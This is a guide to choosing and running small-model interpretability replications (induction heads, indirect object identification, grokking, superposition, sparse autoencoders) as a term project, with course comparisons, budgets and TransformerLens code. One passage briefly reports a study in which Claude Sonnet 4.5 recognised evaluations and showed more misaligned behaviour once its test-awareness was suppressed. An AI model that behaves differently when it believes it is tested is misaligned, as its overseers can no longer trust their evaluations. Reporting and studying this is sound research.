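# Choosing and running a small-model interpretability replication as a term project

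## The five results and the ideas they rest on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's weights and activations produce its behaviour. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and the activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights and a particular input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. An explanation of this kind names the parts that carry out a behaviour, states what each part does, and predicts what will happen when somebody interferes with one of them.

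Much of the work starts from very small models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) with at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96. Because these models are so small, a student can replicate some well-known results in one term.

### One sentence through a transformer

Take the prompt "Mary met John and John thanked", which a competent language model should continue with "Mary".

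A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. Suppose each of the six words here is one token. The embedding matrix $W_E$ assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ may be a few hundred in a small model. GPT-2 and many similar models add to this a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is six vectors, $x_1$ to $x_6$.

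These vectors are the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, so one can examine each term's contribution separately.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head has four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. From the stream the head computes a query at position $i$ and a key and a value at every position $j$:

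$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ scores how well position $j$ matches what position $i$ is looking for. (Implementations usually divide the score by the square root of the head's dimension.) A softmax over the current and earlier positions turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds to the stream at position $i$

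$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The four matrices affect the head's output only through two products. The query-key part, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, determines where the head takes information from, and the output-value part, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what it writes from that information. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can study the two separately, because the head's output is a linear function of the stream if the attention weights are frozen. In the example, a head at "thanked" might put nearly all its weight on "Mary", and its output-value part might turn the vector there into a higher score for "Mary" as the next word.

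An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer follows each attention layer in most transformers. It processes each position separately and adds $W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in} x_i)$ to the stream, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $\sigma(W_{in} x_i)$ are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and have been much harder to explain than attention heads.

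After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps the stream at "thanked" to one logit, an unnormalised score, for each token in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "Mary", the loss is 0.69 when its probability was 0.5 and 3.0 when it was 0.05. To measure the model's preference between two tokens, researchers use the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John", whatever the other logits are.

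Without any layers, the logits would be $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token, so the model could predict only from "thanked" itself. It could learn which words commonly follow "thanked", but it would have no information about Mary, which reaches the last position only through attention. Biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step that GPT-2 applies before each layer and before the unembedding, complicate the algebra but don't change this conclusion.

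### Features and circuits

A single neuron is often a poor unit of explanation, even though it seems the natural one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore speak of features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in activation space. If two features have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ and are present in amounts $f_1$ and $f_2$, the activation is $f_1 W_1 + f_2 W_2$.

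The definition of a feature is still loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They write with the last in mind, though they admit it is slightly circular. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal.

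A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) test such a claim by replacing the output of every component outside the circuit with that component's average output, running the model, and comparing its behaviour with the full model's. Their components are mostly whole attention heads, whereas earlier work on image models built circuits out of features.

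### Why attention pictures and correlations fall short

A plot of attention weights is easy to make, but it is also easy to read too much into. The weight $A_{ij}$ is position $j$'s share of the mixture that the head copies, but it doesn't measure the size of the vector at $j$ or show what the output-value part does with it. In the 2021 framework paper, Elhage and colleagues note that heads often attend to a default token when nothing in the context matches. The value vector at that token is small, so the head can move almost no information even where the plot shows a bright square. Wang and colleagues also found heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the correct name and then lower its logit.

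Heads in different layers also combine. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. On the example prompt, such a head at the second "John" attends to "and" because a head in an earlier layer has added the information that the previous token was "John" to the stream at that position. The induction head's keys use this information. Someone who studies only the induction head can describe its attention correctly but will miss the earlier head's role in producing it.

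Correlations have a different weakness, which is that two things can occur together because a third causes both. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads appeared just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers call their evidence for large models correlational and claim causal evidence only for small models, in which they removed heads and measured the damage. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) are similarly careful about the striking periodic patterns in their network, which they call "suggestive evidence" and then test by intervention.

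### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative to see whether the behaviour depends on it. The choice of replacement matters more than beginners expect.

Suppose one head writes a single number $a$, and later layers turn it into a logit difference between "Mary" and "John" of $3(a - 4)$. When Mary is the right answer, $a$ is 5 and the difference is +3. When John is right, $a$ is 3 and the difference is −3. Zero ablation sets $a$ to 0 and gives −12, a much larger difference in John's direction than any ordinary sentence produces. This happens because zero ablation removes both the head's information and a constant that the later layers depend on. Mean ablation sets $a$ to its average, 4, and gives a difference of 0 between the names, which is the result we should expect from removing only the head's information.

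Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and replaced activations with their means instead. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. If every sentence in the reference set repeated a name, the average would still carry the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs for the task.

Even a well-chosen ablation can understate a component's role, because other components may compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites earlier work in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that contributes +2 to the logit difference would lower that difference by only 0.6.

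### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. The experimenter picks a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect. They run the model on one prompt and store its activations, then run it on the other while overwriting a chosen activation with its stored value, and measure the change in the logit difference. A sweep repeats this for every head or layer.

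For the prompt about Mary and John, a suitable corrupted version is "Mary met John and Alice thanked", which gives the model little reason to prefer Mary to John. Suppose that two heads, A and B, each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Later layers might need both signals, with a logit difference of $3\min(A,B)$, or be content with either, with $3\max(A,B)$. Patching head A alone then gives these logit differences:

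| What later layers compute | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean run with A from the corrupted run | Corrupted run with A from the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\min(A,B)$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $3\max(A,B)$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient. In the upper row only noising shows that A matters, and in the lower row only denoising does. Heimersheim and Nanda describe real counterparts of both cases. A later head that depends on an earlier one resembles the upper row, and a head with a backup resembles the lower. A student who runs the sweep in only one direction can miss a component that the other direction would have found.

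The pair of prompts determines which components a patching experiment can detect. With "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest "The Louvre is in" to locate the components that handle the landmark, and an Italian version of the sentence to locate those that handle the language. The experiment cannot detect components that treat both prompts alike, however important they are. Ablation lacks this selectivity because it removes everything a component carries.

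The same authors prefer the logit difference to probability as a measure. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, but it changes the logit difference by the same amount each time. The logit difference can still mislead when the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, because a patch that merely damages the model will also improve the logit difference. Looking at the two logits separately reveals this.

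Patching is a standard technique, but Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants in the literature and little agreement on how to choose among them. A replication therefore has to use the same prompts, patching direction and measure as the original before it can compare numbers. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching only some directions within an activation needs extra care, because it can look as if you have found the mechanism when you haven't.

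### The five candidates

The report covers the five results in order of how much of the system the student controls, from most to least.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues train tiny ReLU networks to compress and rebuild artificial data. They claim that these networks store more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning rarely active. In one case, a network fits five features into two dimensions by arranging them as a pentagon. The student trains the network on data they generated, so they know the true features in advance.

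In grokking, a network begins to generalise to held-out data long after it has fitted its training data. Nanda and colleagues studied this in a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113, and claim that the network adds them by turning them into rotations around a circle. The problem has only 12,769 possible inputs. The student again trains the model, but has to work out what it has learned.

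The 2021 framework paper introduced induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues gave them a measurable definition. The claim about small models is that two heads in successive layers together continue a sequence A B … A with B, even when the tokens are random. A student can download a small trained model or train one with two attention layers. Either way, the student makes up the test sequences.

For indirect object identification, the student downloads a trained model and controls only the prompts and the interventions. The model is GPT-2 small, a public model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Its task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues claim that a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes produces most of this behavior.

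Sparse autoencoders are networks that reconstruct a model's activations using only a few of their many units at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained them on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and examined 4,096 learned features in detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) claim that these units are easier to interpret than those that comparable methods find. The student downloads a language model, keeps its weights fixed and trains only the autoencoder, which takes far less computation than training the language model did. The student can't check the learned features against a known answer, because nobody knows which features the language model uses.

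## What makes a result suitable for a term project

"Replication" can mean several kinds of work, so an instructor has to decide which kind to assign as well as which of the five results to use.

### Rerun, reimplementation and extension

In a rerun, the student runs the authors' code to get their figure again. This can take as little as an afternoon, and it shows that the published figure follows from the published code and data, though not that the code does what the paper describes. *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, mentions that bugs could improve the results, and a rerun would repeat those bugs. The student learns to set up the software and sees how researchers organise a finished experiment, but can get the right figure without understanding any of the mathematics.

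In a reimplementation, the student writes the experiment from the paper's description and compares the result with the published one. Agreement is stronger evidence than a successful rerun of the original code, because two separately written programs are unlikely to contain errors that produce the same value. The student also learns more, because they have to settle every detail themselves, such as which prompts to average over in a mean ablation. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the student's code, the paper's description or the original result. The Gradient cites Chris Drummond's argument that rerunning the original code is desirable but not sufficient for good science. If nobody can reproduce a result without that code, the paper may have left out what made the experiment work.

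In an extension, the student changes one condition of the original experiment, such as the model, the task, the metric or the seed (the number that fixes the random choices of a training run), to test how far the claim holds. This can produce a finding that nobody has published, but it needs a working replication as its baseline. When a pattern of attention heads disappears in a new model, the student can attribute this to the model only if the same code found the pattern in the original model.

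In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reran an earlier paper's experiments and extended them in several ways. Four of the five researchers were students at the University of Amsterdam. The original paper, by Ortu and colleagues (2024), uses prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small can continue this with the fact ("Apple") or copy the false statement ("Google"), and the paper claims that a few attention heads largely determine which it does. The original code was spread over several branches and many scripts no longer worked, so the Amsterdam team repaired it instead of starting from scratch.

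Ortu and colleagues had written that they kept only prompts that the model completes correctly without the "Redefine" sentence. The team also checked the data and found that, for GPT-2 small, this was true of only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. The main findings held after the team refiltered the prompts, but a rerun without this check would have missed the error. The team's extensions gave less support to the original claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, a larger and newer model, the heads were much less specialised. When the team replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the logit of the copied answer fell markedly.

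### Tests for a candidate result

A suitable result includes a claim that could turn out to be false. "Sparse autoencoders find interpretable features" is too vague, because anyone who looks through enough latents (the autoencoder's hidden units) will find some that seem interpretable. "People rate latents as more interpretable than neurons when they don't know which they are rating" is better, because the ratings could favor neurons. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), another reproduction of the work by Ortu and colleagues, tests the hypothesis that every head with a significant part in the competition consistently supports either the fact or the false statement. One such head that supports the fact on some prompts and the false statement on others would refute it.

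Students also need a published number to aim for, and they should decide in advance how far their result may deviate from it. The instructors of Adam Mickiewicz University's *Group Research Project* accept a deviation of 10%, which is sensible for many quantities but not all. If a paper reports an accuracy of 99%, a student who gets 89.1% would pass, even though their error rate is 10.9% instead of 1%. When the reported accuracy is this high, it is better to set the tolerance on the error rate.

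When a result varies with the random seed, a correct replication can look wrong. Suppose a paper reports that a network reaches some accuracy after 10,000 training steps, and a student's correct code takes 7,000, 9,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 15,000 steps with five seeds. The mean, 10,600, is within 10% of the published value, but only two of the five runs are that close. A student who tried a single seed would probably conclude that their code was broken. Indirect object identification avoids this problem because everyone downloads the same weights for GPT-2 small, and only the sample of prompts varies.

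Adam Mickiewicz University limits the longest training run to four hours on a laptop, so repeating it with five seeds could take 20 hours, or two to three nights. Students also need time for failed runs. Dotsinski and colleagues used 57 hours of GPU and CPU time for their final results and another 40.5, about 70% more, for tests and failures. They worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters on a data-centre GPU, so most of the five results need far less computing time than theirs.

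Prerequisites differ between the results. A student can begin toy models of superposition without knowing how attention works, but needs to understand attention, ablation and patching to follow the main experiments on indirect object identification. Northeastern University (2026) requires linear algebra, probability, deep learning, Python and PyTorch (the usual software library for neural networks) for its interpretability course, and the same list would serve as general preparation here.

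The project should also yield a partial result by mid-term that would be worth reporting if the rest failed. For indirect object identification, students can measure GPT-2 small's average logit difference over a set of prompts long before they recover any of the circuit. A project whose only result comes from one long training run at the end is a bad choice, even if that result would be very interesting.

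A good extension reuses almost all of the replication's code. One of the Amsterdam team's extensions only replaced the word "Redefine" with "Fact Check", "Verify" and three other instructions. New data can cause more trouble. The team took 8,346 samples from a second dataset, MQuAKE, but GPT-2 small completed only about 500 of the basic prompts correctly, and 228 samples remained after further filtering. Students should check that the model can do the new task before they commit to it.

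Finally, a result's suitability depends on how much of the solution is already public. A team can lose weeks to a detail that the paper omits if there is no public code to consult. But when a complete worked notebook is available, such as those in the ARENA exercises, a matching figure is weak evidence that the students did or understood the work. The best candidates have public code for the baseline but no published answer for the extension.

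### How courses set the project

Stanford's *CS 221M Final Project Description* asks students to explain the motivation, methods and analysis of one key experiment rather than replicate an entire paper, since most interpretability projects already have a repository for that. Students submit either a notebook that mixes code and text or a repository with a short report. They may choose any interpretability paper from the past five years, so the 2021 framework paper will be ineligible from 2027.

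According to Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, the replication project makes up 75% of the grade. The course encourages groups of two or three. They choose a paper in week 5, get a mentor in week 6 and bring code for one figure to class in week 7. That gives them two weeks to replicate a figure, which is realistic for one experiment but not for a whole paper. They present a poster in week 10. The instructors grade whether the group replicated a key figure and whether another student could follow the code and the explanation. Groups can also do independent research, but only in addition to the replication.

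Aryaman, a PhD student at Stanford, uses an even smaller replication project to select research students. Applicants reproduce a single result in a notebook, ideally with fewer than ten code cells, and a negative result is acceptable.

Adam Mickiewicz University requires students to reproduce more of a paper. Teams of three to five choose from 24 papers that the instructors have checked are feasible on a modern laptop with about 40 days of work. They reproduce one main table or figure, run at least one ablation from the paper, and list everything they changed. (Ablation here has the broader meaning of removing part of a method to see whether it matters.) The suggested timetable gives ten days each to reading and derivation, the baseline, the ablation, and writing.

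None of this report's five results is in the *Group Research Project* catalogue. The catalogue's interpretability section has only Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions behind a classification, and a method for plotting how a network's loss changes around its trained weights. But a team may propose another paper in a one-page form, which any instructor could use, that names the experiment and the ablation and estimates the model size, dataset size and training time. The catalogue estimates about 100 person-hours of work at half an hour per member per day, but this is right only for a team of five, and a team of three would have 60.

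Courses at Saarland and Heidelberg teach the methods before students start a project. Saarland University's *Software Project* (2025) spends six sessions before Christmas on methods, including activation patching, circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders. Students then work on a small project of their own from January to the end of March, with an intermediate presentation in mid-February. The course earns 8 credits for master's students and 12 for bachelor's students, and the instructor compares the work to a bachelor's thesis. At the usual 25 to 30 hours per credit, a master's student would spend 200 to 240 hours on the whole course. At Heidelberg, Riemenschneider's *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) assigns papers on four of the five results during term, with an implementation project afterwards.

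Northeastern's Neural Mechanics course asks for new research instead. Each team has a PhD student from another field, at least one graduate student in computer science or machine learning, and a mentor from the Bau Lab. The team studies how language models encode a concept from the PhD student's field and aims for a publishable paper. The course assigns the papers on indirect object identification and grokking as readings for weeks 8 and 9. In Bau Lab's *Week 0*, the instructors tell teams to ask whether their question is feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant. A plain replication would not be novel. Because these teams have no published answer to check their results against, they depend more on their mentors, weekly project updates and approaching the same question with several methods.

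### What student replications have produced

Master's students in AI at the University of Amsterdam take a compulsory course, FACT-AI (fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency in AI), in which they replicate papers from leading machine learning conferences. They submit their reports to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a recurring call for such studies. Amsterdam students wrote 21 of the 43 papers accepted in the 2021 challenge and won the best paper award and two outstanding paper awards (University of Amsterdam, *Successful FACT-AI course leads to student awards*, 2022).

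These are counts of accepted papers, not a success rate. The conditions were also generous. FACT-AI runs full-time for four weeks, so a group of four, the size of the winning team, has about 640 person-hours at 40 hours a week. Every group has its own experienced supervisor. Paul Hilders, one of the winners, credited this supervision and the quality of his fellow students.

Small interpretability results can also lead to publishable student work. In July 2025, the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) gave a reproducibility certification to a study by Tijs Wiegman, Leyla Perotti and colleagues, which also examined the paper by Ortu and colleagues. Maria Heuss in Amsterdam co-authored both this study and the one by Dotsinski and colleagues. Students in a practical course at the University of Siegen (2025) published their replications as technical reports rather than journal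 articles.

The Reproducibility Challenge is now an official track of the 2026 NeurIPS conference. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes reproducibility as "not a binary outcome". The organisers say the most insightful submissions tested specific claims in new settings, and they value a careful failure to reproduce as highly as a confirmation. TMLR must accept a report before the challenge will consider it, and the deadline for this year's edition was 30 September. Since journal review may well outlast a term, publication should be a possible bonus rather than a course requirement.

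In July and August 2026, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to reproduce ICML conference papers with coding agents. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. Independent teams obtained conflicting results on 242 papers. A student's single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a paper, and an agent can now sometimes complete a successful rerun.

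### A budget of 180 hours

A team of three that works 6 hours a week for 10 weeks has 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 person-hours, or 18 a week. One reasonable division is:

| Work | Person-hours | Weeks of team time |
|---|---|---|
| Background reading and exercises | 45 | 2.5 |
| Replication, including debugging | 72 | 4 |
| Extension | 27 | 1.5 |
| Writing and presentation | 36 | 2 |

The team can't divide the background work, because each member needs to understand the method. The 45 hours therefore give each student only 15, which is tight for someone who has never seen a transformer. Meeting time is also easy to overlook. Meeting for an hour a week with all three members takes 30 person-hours over the term, a sixth of the total, and this time has to come out of the hours in the four rows.

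The replication ends halfway through week 7, about when Stanford's groups show their first figure. If the team has no matching figure by then, it should use the 27 extension hours to look for the cause and report what it finds. If the replication works, those hours are enough to change the seed, the prompts or perhaps the model, but hardly enough to build a new dataset. The whole budget is less than a third of what a FACT-AI group of four has, so instructors shouldn't expect a comparable paper.

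### Old results and current research

The strongest objection to all five results is their age. They date from 2021 to 2023, and many researchers have since moved to larger models and more practical aims. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now works on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. The team called on researchers in industry and academia to join this effort.

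One of the team's examples, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, is very different from finding the algorithm a tiny transformer uses to add two numbers. The model, which Anthropic released in 2025, showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was also good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

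The DeepMind team doesn't count toy models or GPT-2 small among its "robustly useful settings". It considers them so artificial and so far from the most capable models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. The weaker specialisation that Dotsinski and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B gives this concern some support. The DeepMind team also gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after working on them for much of 2024. It had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, for example, but they mostly didn't. Nanda, a co-author of the grokking paper, presented the change of direction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

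But a result's value for teaching is different from its value for research. Suppose a student's patching sweep singles out an unexpected attention head. In a model that nobody has studied, the student can't easily tell whether this is a discovery or the effect of reading activations from the wrong token. In GPT-2 small, they can compare the head with the published circuit, suspect a mistake and look for it. After doing this a few times, they learn which mistakes look like findings. The DeepMind team itself warns that researchers easily fool themselves. It accepts simple predictions about the effects of interventions as proxy tasks. A replication consists largely of such predictions, which the student can check against published outcomes.

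A known answer can still tempt students to adjust their code until the numbers match, so they should write down their predictions and how much error they will accept before running anything. It is unclear how well skill at replication transfers to current research, since the course results above don't include a comparison with beginners who started on an open problem.

Researchers also disagree about the pragmatic approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply from 2026, argues that judging interpretability by metrics favors work that scores well, whether or not it improves understanding. The DeepMind team doesn't want reverse-engineering to stop and accepts that projects on toy models can be excellent if they have a convincing purpose.

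A team can respond to the objection by choosing an extension that repeats one measurement from the original experiment on a larger or newer model. Students who already know the methods and have a mentor would probably make better use of the term by working on an open question like those at Northeastern.

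## Software, public models and the ARENA exercises

Ablation and activation patching both require a student to stop a model partway through its computation, read an activation and sometimes replace it. Students can do this in a few lines of code with TransformerLens, a free Python library that Neel Nanda created in 2022. Public exercises built on the library cover much of what a term project needs. However, a major TransformerLens release in April 2026 changed some defaults, so code copied from older notebooks can now give wrong numbers.

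### Loading, caching and ablating

TransformerLens loads a model, caches its activations (stores them for inspection) and lets the user edit them through hooks. A hook is a function that the user attaches to a named point in the model. The function receives the activation at that point, and the model continues with whatever the function returns.

The following code loads GPT-2 small, caches a run and ablates one attention head:

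```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()

prompt = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)

def zero_head(v, hook):      # v: (batch, position, head, 64)
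    v = v.clone()
    v[:, :, 9, :] = 0
    return v

ablated = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.v.hook_out", zero_head)])

mary = model.to_tokens(" Mary", prepend_bos=False)[0, 0]
john = model.to_tokens(" John", prepend_bos=False)[0, 0]
for run in (logits, ablated):
    print((run[0, -1, mary] - run[0, -1, john]).item())
```

The function `zero_head` sets the value vectors of head 9 in layer 9 (both numbered from 0) to zero, which makes the head's output zero too. The last two lines print the logit difference before and after this ablation. For a mean ablation, the student would insert an average instead of 0. For activation patching, the student would insert the values from another run's cache.

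Without TransformerLens, the student would first have to find out how Hugging Face's GPT-2 code arranges the activations. The code computes the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads in one multiplication, which gives 3 × 768 = 2,304 numbers per position. The values of head 9 are numbers 2,112 to 2,175. The student would have to attach a PyTorch hook to the module that does this multiplication, overwrite the right slice and remove the hook afterwards, because a forgotten hook changes every later run. Other models use other layouts, so the student would have to repeat this work to add a second model. TransformerLens gives corresponding activations the same names in most models.

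Caching every activation takes little memory for short prompts but a lot for long ones. At GPT-2's maximum of 1,024 tokens, the attention weights of its 144 heads take up 144 × 1,024² × 4 bytes, or about 600 MB, for a single prompt. The `names_filter` argument restricts the cache to the activations a student needs.

### What changed in version 3.0

TransformerLens 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026. Earlier versions loaded models through a class called HookedTransformer, a single transformer implementation, and the developers had to convert each new architecture to fit it. The conversion was slow, and any deviation from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug. The new class, TransformerBridge, keeps the Hugging Face model and attaches hooks to it through an adapter for each architecture. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports that the library supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models,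 compared with about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out.

HookedTransformer is deprecated. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, it will work throughout version 3 and be removed in the next major version. Most old notebooks should still run for now. The old hook names also still work, but new code should use the new ones, such as `blocks.0.hook_in` instead of `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`.

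TransformerLens has developed quickly since then. Depscope's package directory page, *transformer-lens*, lists version 3.1.0, and a later copy of the TransformerLens repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, lists support for more than 140 architecture families and 15,000 models. Some of the documentation is out of date. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the new loading function lacks the options `n_ctx` and `n_devices`, but the project's reference page for the code, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, includes both. Students can check which options their installed version accepts by calling Python's `help()` on the function.

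### Why an old notebook can give different numbers

HookedTransformer also rewrote a model's weights while loading them, in a way that preserved the model's probabilities and made its internal activations easier to analyse. TransformerBridge leaves the weights as Hugging Face supplies them unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

The most important step in this processing is folding layer normalisation. Before the unembedding, GPT-2 subtracts the mean from the stream vector, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. Let $u$ be the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John". The logit difference is then

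$$\Delta = \sum_c \frac{\gamma \odot (c - \bar{c})}{\sigma} \cdot u + \beta \cdot u$$

Here $c$ runs over every vector added to the stream (the embeddings, the output of each head and MLP layer, and the biases), $\bar{c}$ is the mean of its entries, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Direct logit attribution treats each term of the sum as the contribution of the corresponding component to the answer.

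Folding multiplies $\gamma$ into the unembedding matrix in advance. An older notebook can therefore compute $(c - \bar{c})/\sigma \cdot u$ and get the right contributions, because its $u$ already contains $\gamma$. The same code omits $\gamma$ when run on raw weights.

Suppose that, after centring and division by $\sigma$, head A's output is 1 in one dimension and head B's is 2 in another. Let $u$ be 1 in both dimensions, and let $\gamma$ be 3 in A's dimension and 0.5 in B's. The true contributions are then 3 for A and 1 for B. A student who leaves out $\gamma$ gets 1 and 2, and wrongly concludes that B matters more. The mistake doesn't change the model's probability for "Mary" or cause a Python error.

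The other default steps affect different measurements:

| Processing step | What it does | What can change without it |
|---|---|---|
| `center_writing_weights` | Removes the mean from every vector that a component adds to the stream | The lengths of stream vectors, and attributions that don't subtract the mean themselves |
| `center_unembed` | Subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary from every logit | Single logits, but not logit differences |
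| `fold_value_biases` | Moves the constant part of each head's values into the layer's output bias | The effect of setting a head to zero |

The last row matters for the ablation code above. GPT-2's value vectors include a bias $b_V$, and because the attention weights sum to one, the head adds the same vector $W_O b_V$ at every position, wherever it attends. Zeroing the head also removes this constant if the weights are raw, but not if they are processed, because processing moves the constant elsewhere in the layer. Two students can therefore zero the same head in the same model and get different results. Mean ablation gives the same result with either set of weights, because the average includes the constant.

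### Pinning versions and testing

The danger is greatest when a person or coding assistant updates only the deprecated loading call in an old notebook. For a rerun, installing the version the notebook was written for is safer. For example, `pip install "transformer_lens==2.16.1"` installs a release that piwheels' *transformer-lens* dates to 19 June 2025. The looser `~=2.0`, which TransformerLens recommends for old Python versions, accepts any version 2 release, so two team members can end up with different releases.

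New work should use a fixed release of TransformerLens version 3. Teams should also fix the versions of PyTorch and Hugging Face's `transformers` library, because TransformerBridge runs Hugging Face's code. For instance, version 5 of `transformers` changed how the library turns batches of tokens back into text, and the TransformerLens developers had to adapt their code. The command `pip freeze > requirements.txt` records every installed version.

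To catch a processing error, students can add up all the contributions, including the bias term, and compare the total with the model's logit difference. In the example with heads A and B, the faulty attribution adds up to 3, but the model's difference is 4. Checking that the model still predicts "Mary" will not reveal such an error. Students can also run one prompt under version 2, save the logit difference and one head's contribution, and check that the new code gives the same values up to rounding.

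The contents of each hook are also worth checking. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* contradicts itself on `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out`, describing it once as the residual stream after attention and once as the attention layer's output. A student can find out which is right in a minute by adding up the cached vectors, because in GPT-2 the stream entering a block plus the outputs of its attention and MLP layers must equal the stream leaving it.

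### Other libraries

nnsight, a library from the Bau Lab at Northeastern and its collaborators, lets students read and change activations in almost any PyTorch model. They write their interventions inside a tracing block and refer to the model's parts by their original names, so they need to know more about its code than with TransformerLens. In return, they can study unusual architectures and run experiments on remote servers that host models too large for their own computers. The nnsight website also has "mini-paper" tutorials, which work through individual published experiments and are about the right size for a first exercise.

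The usual choice for sparse autoencoders is SAELens, which can train new autoencoders and load published ones. TransformerLens once had its own class for them, but the developers removed it in version 2.0 and directed users to SAELens. Students can use the Neuronpedia website to look up a latent of a published autoencoder and read the texts that activate it most strongly. They can do this before training anything, and later compare their own latents with the published ones.

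circuit-tracer builds attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. A replication of the five results doesn't require it. It would suit an extension of the sparse autoencoder project, but students would have to learn a further method first.

### Small public models

GPT-2 small, the model used to study indirect object identification, has 124 million parameters and runs on a laptop. Students who want to know when a behaviour appears during training need a model with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, has 154 checkpoints per model, and the smaller models also run on a laptop. TransformerLens loads a checkpoint if the student adds an argument such as `checkpoint_value=1000`. After the first 1,000 training steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart,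 so students can't observe what happens between them.

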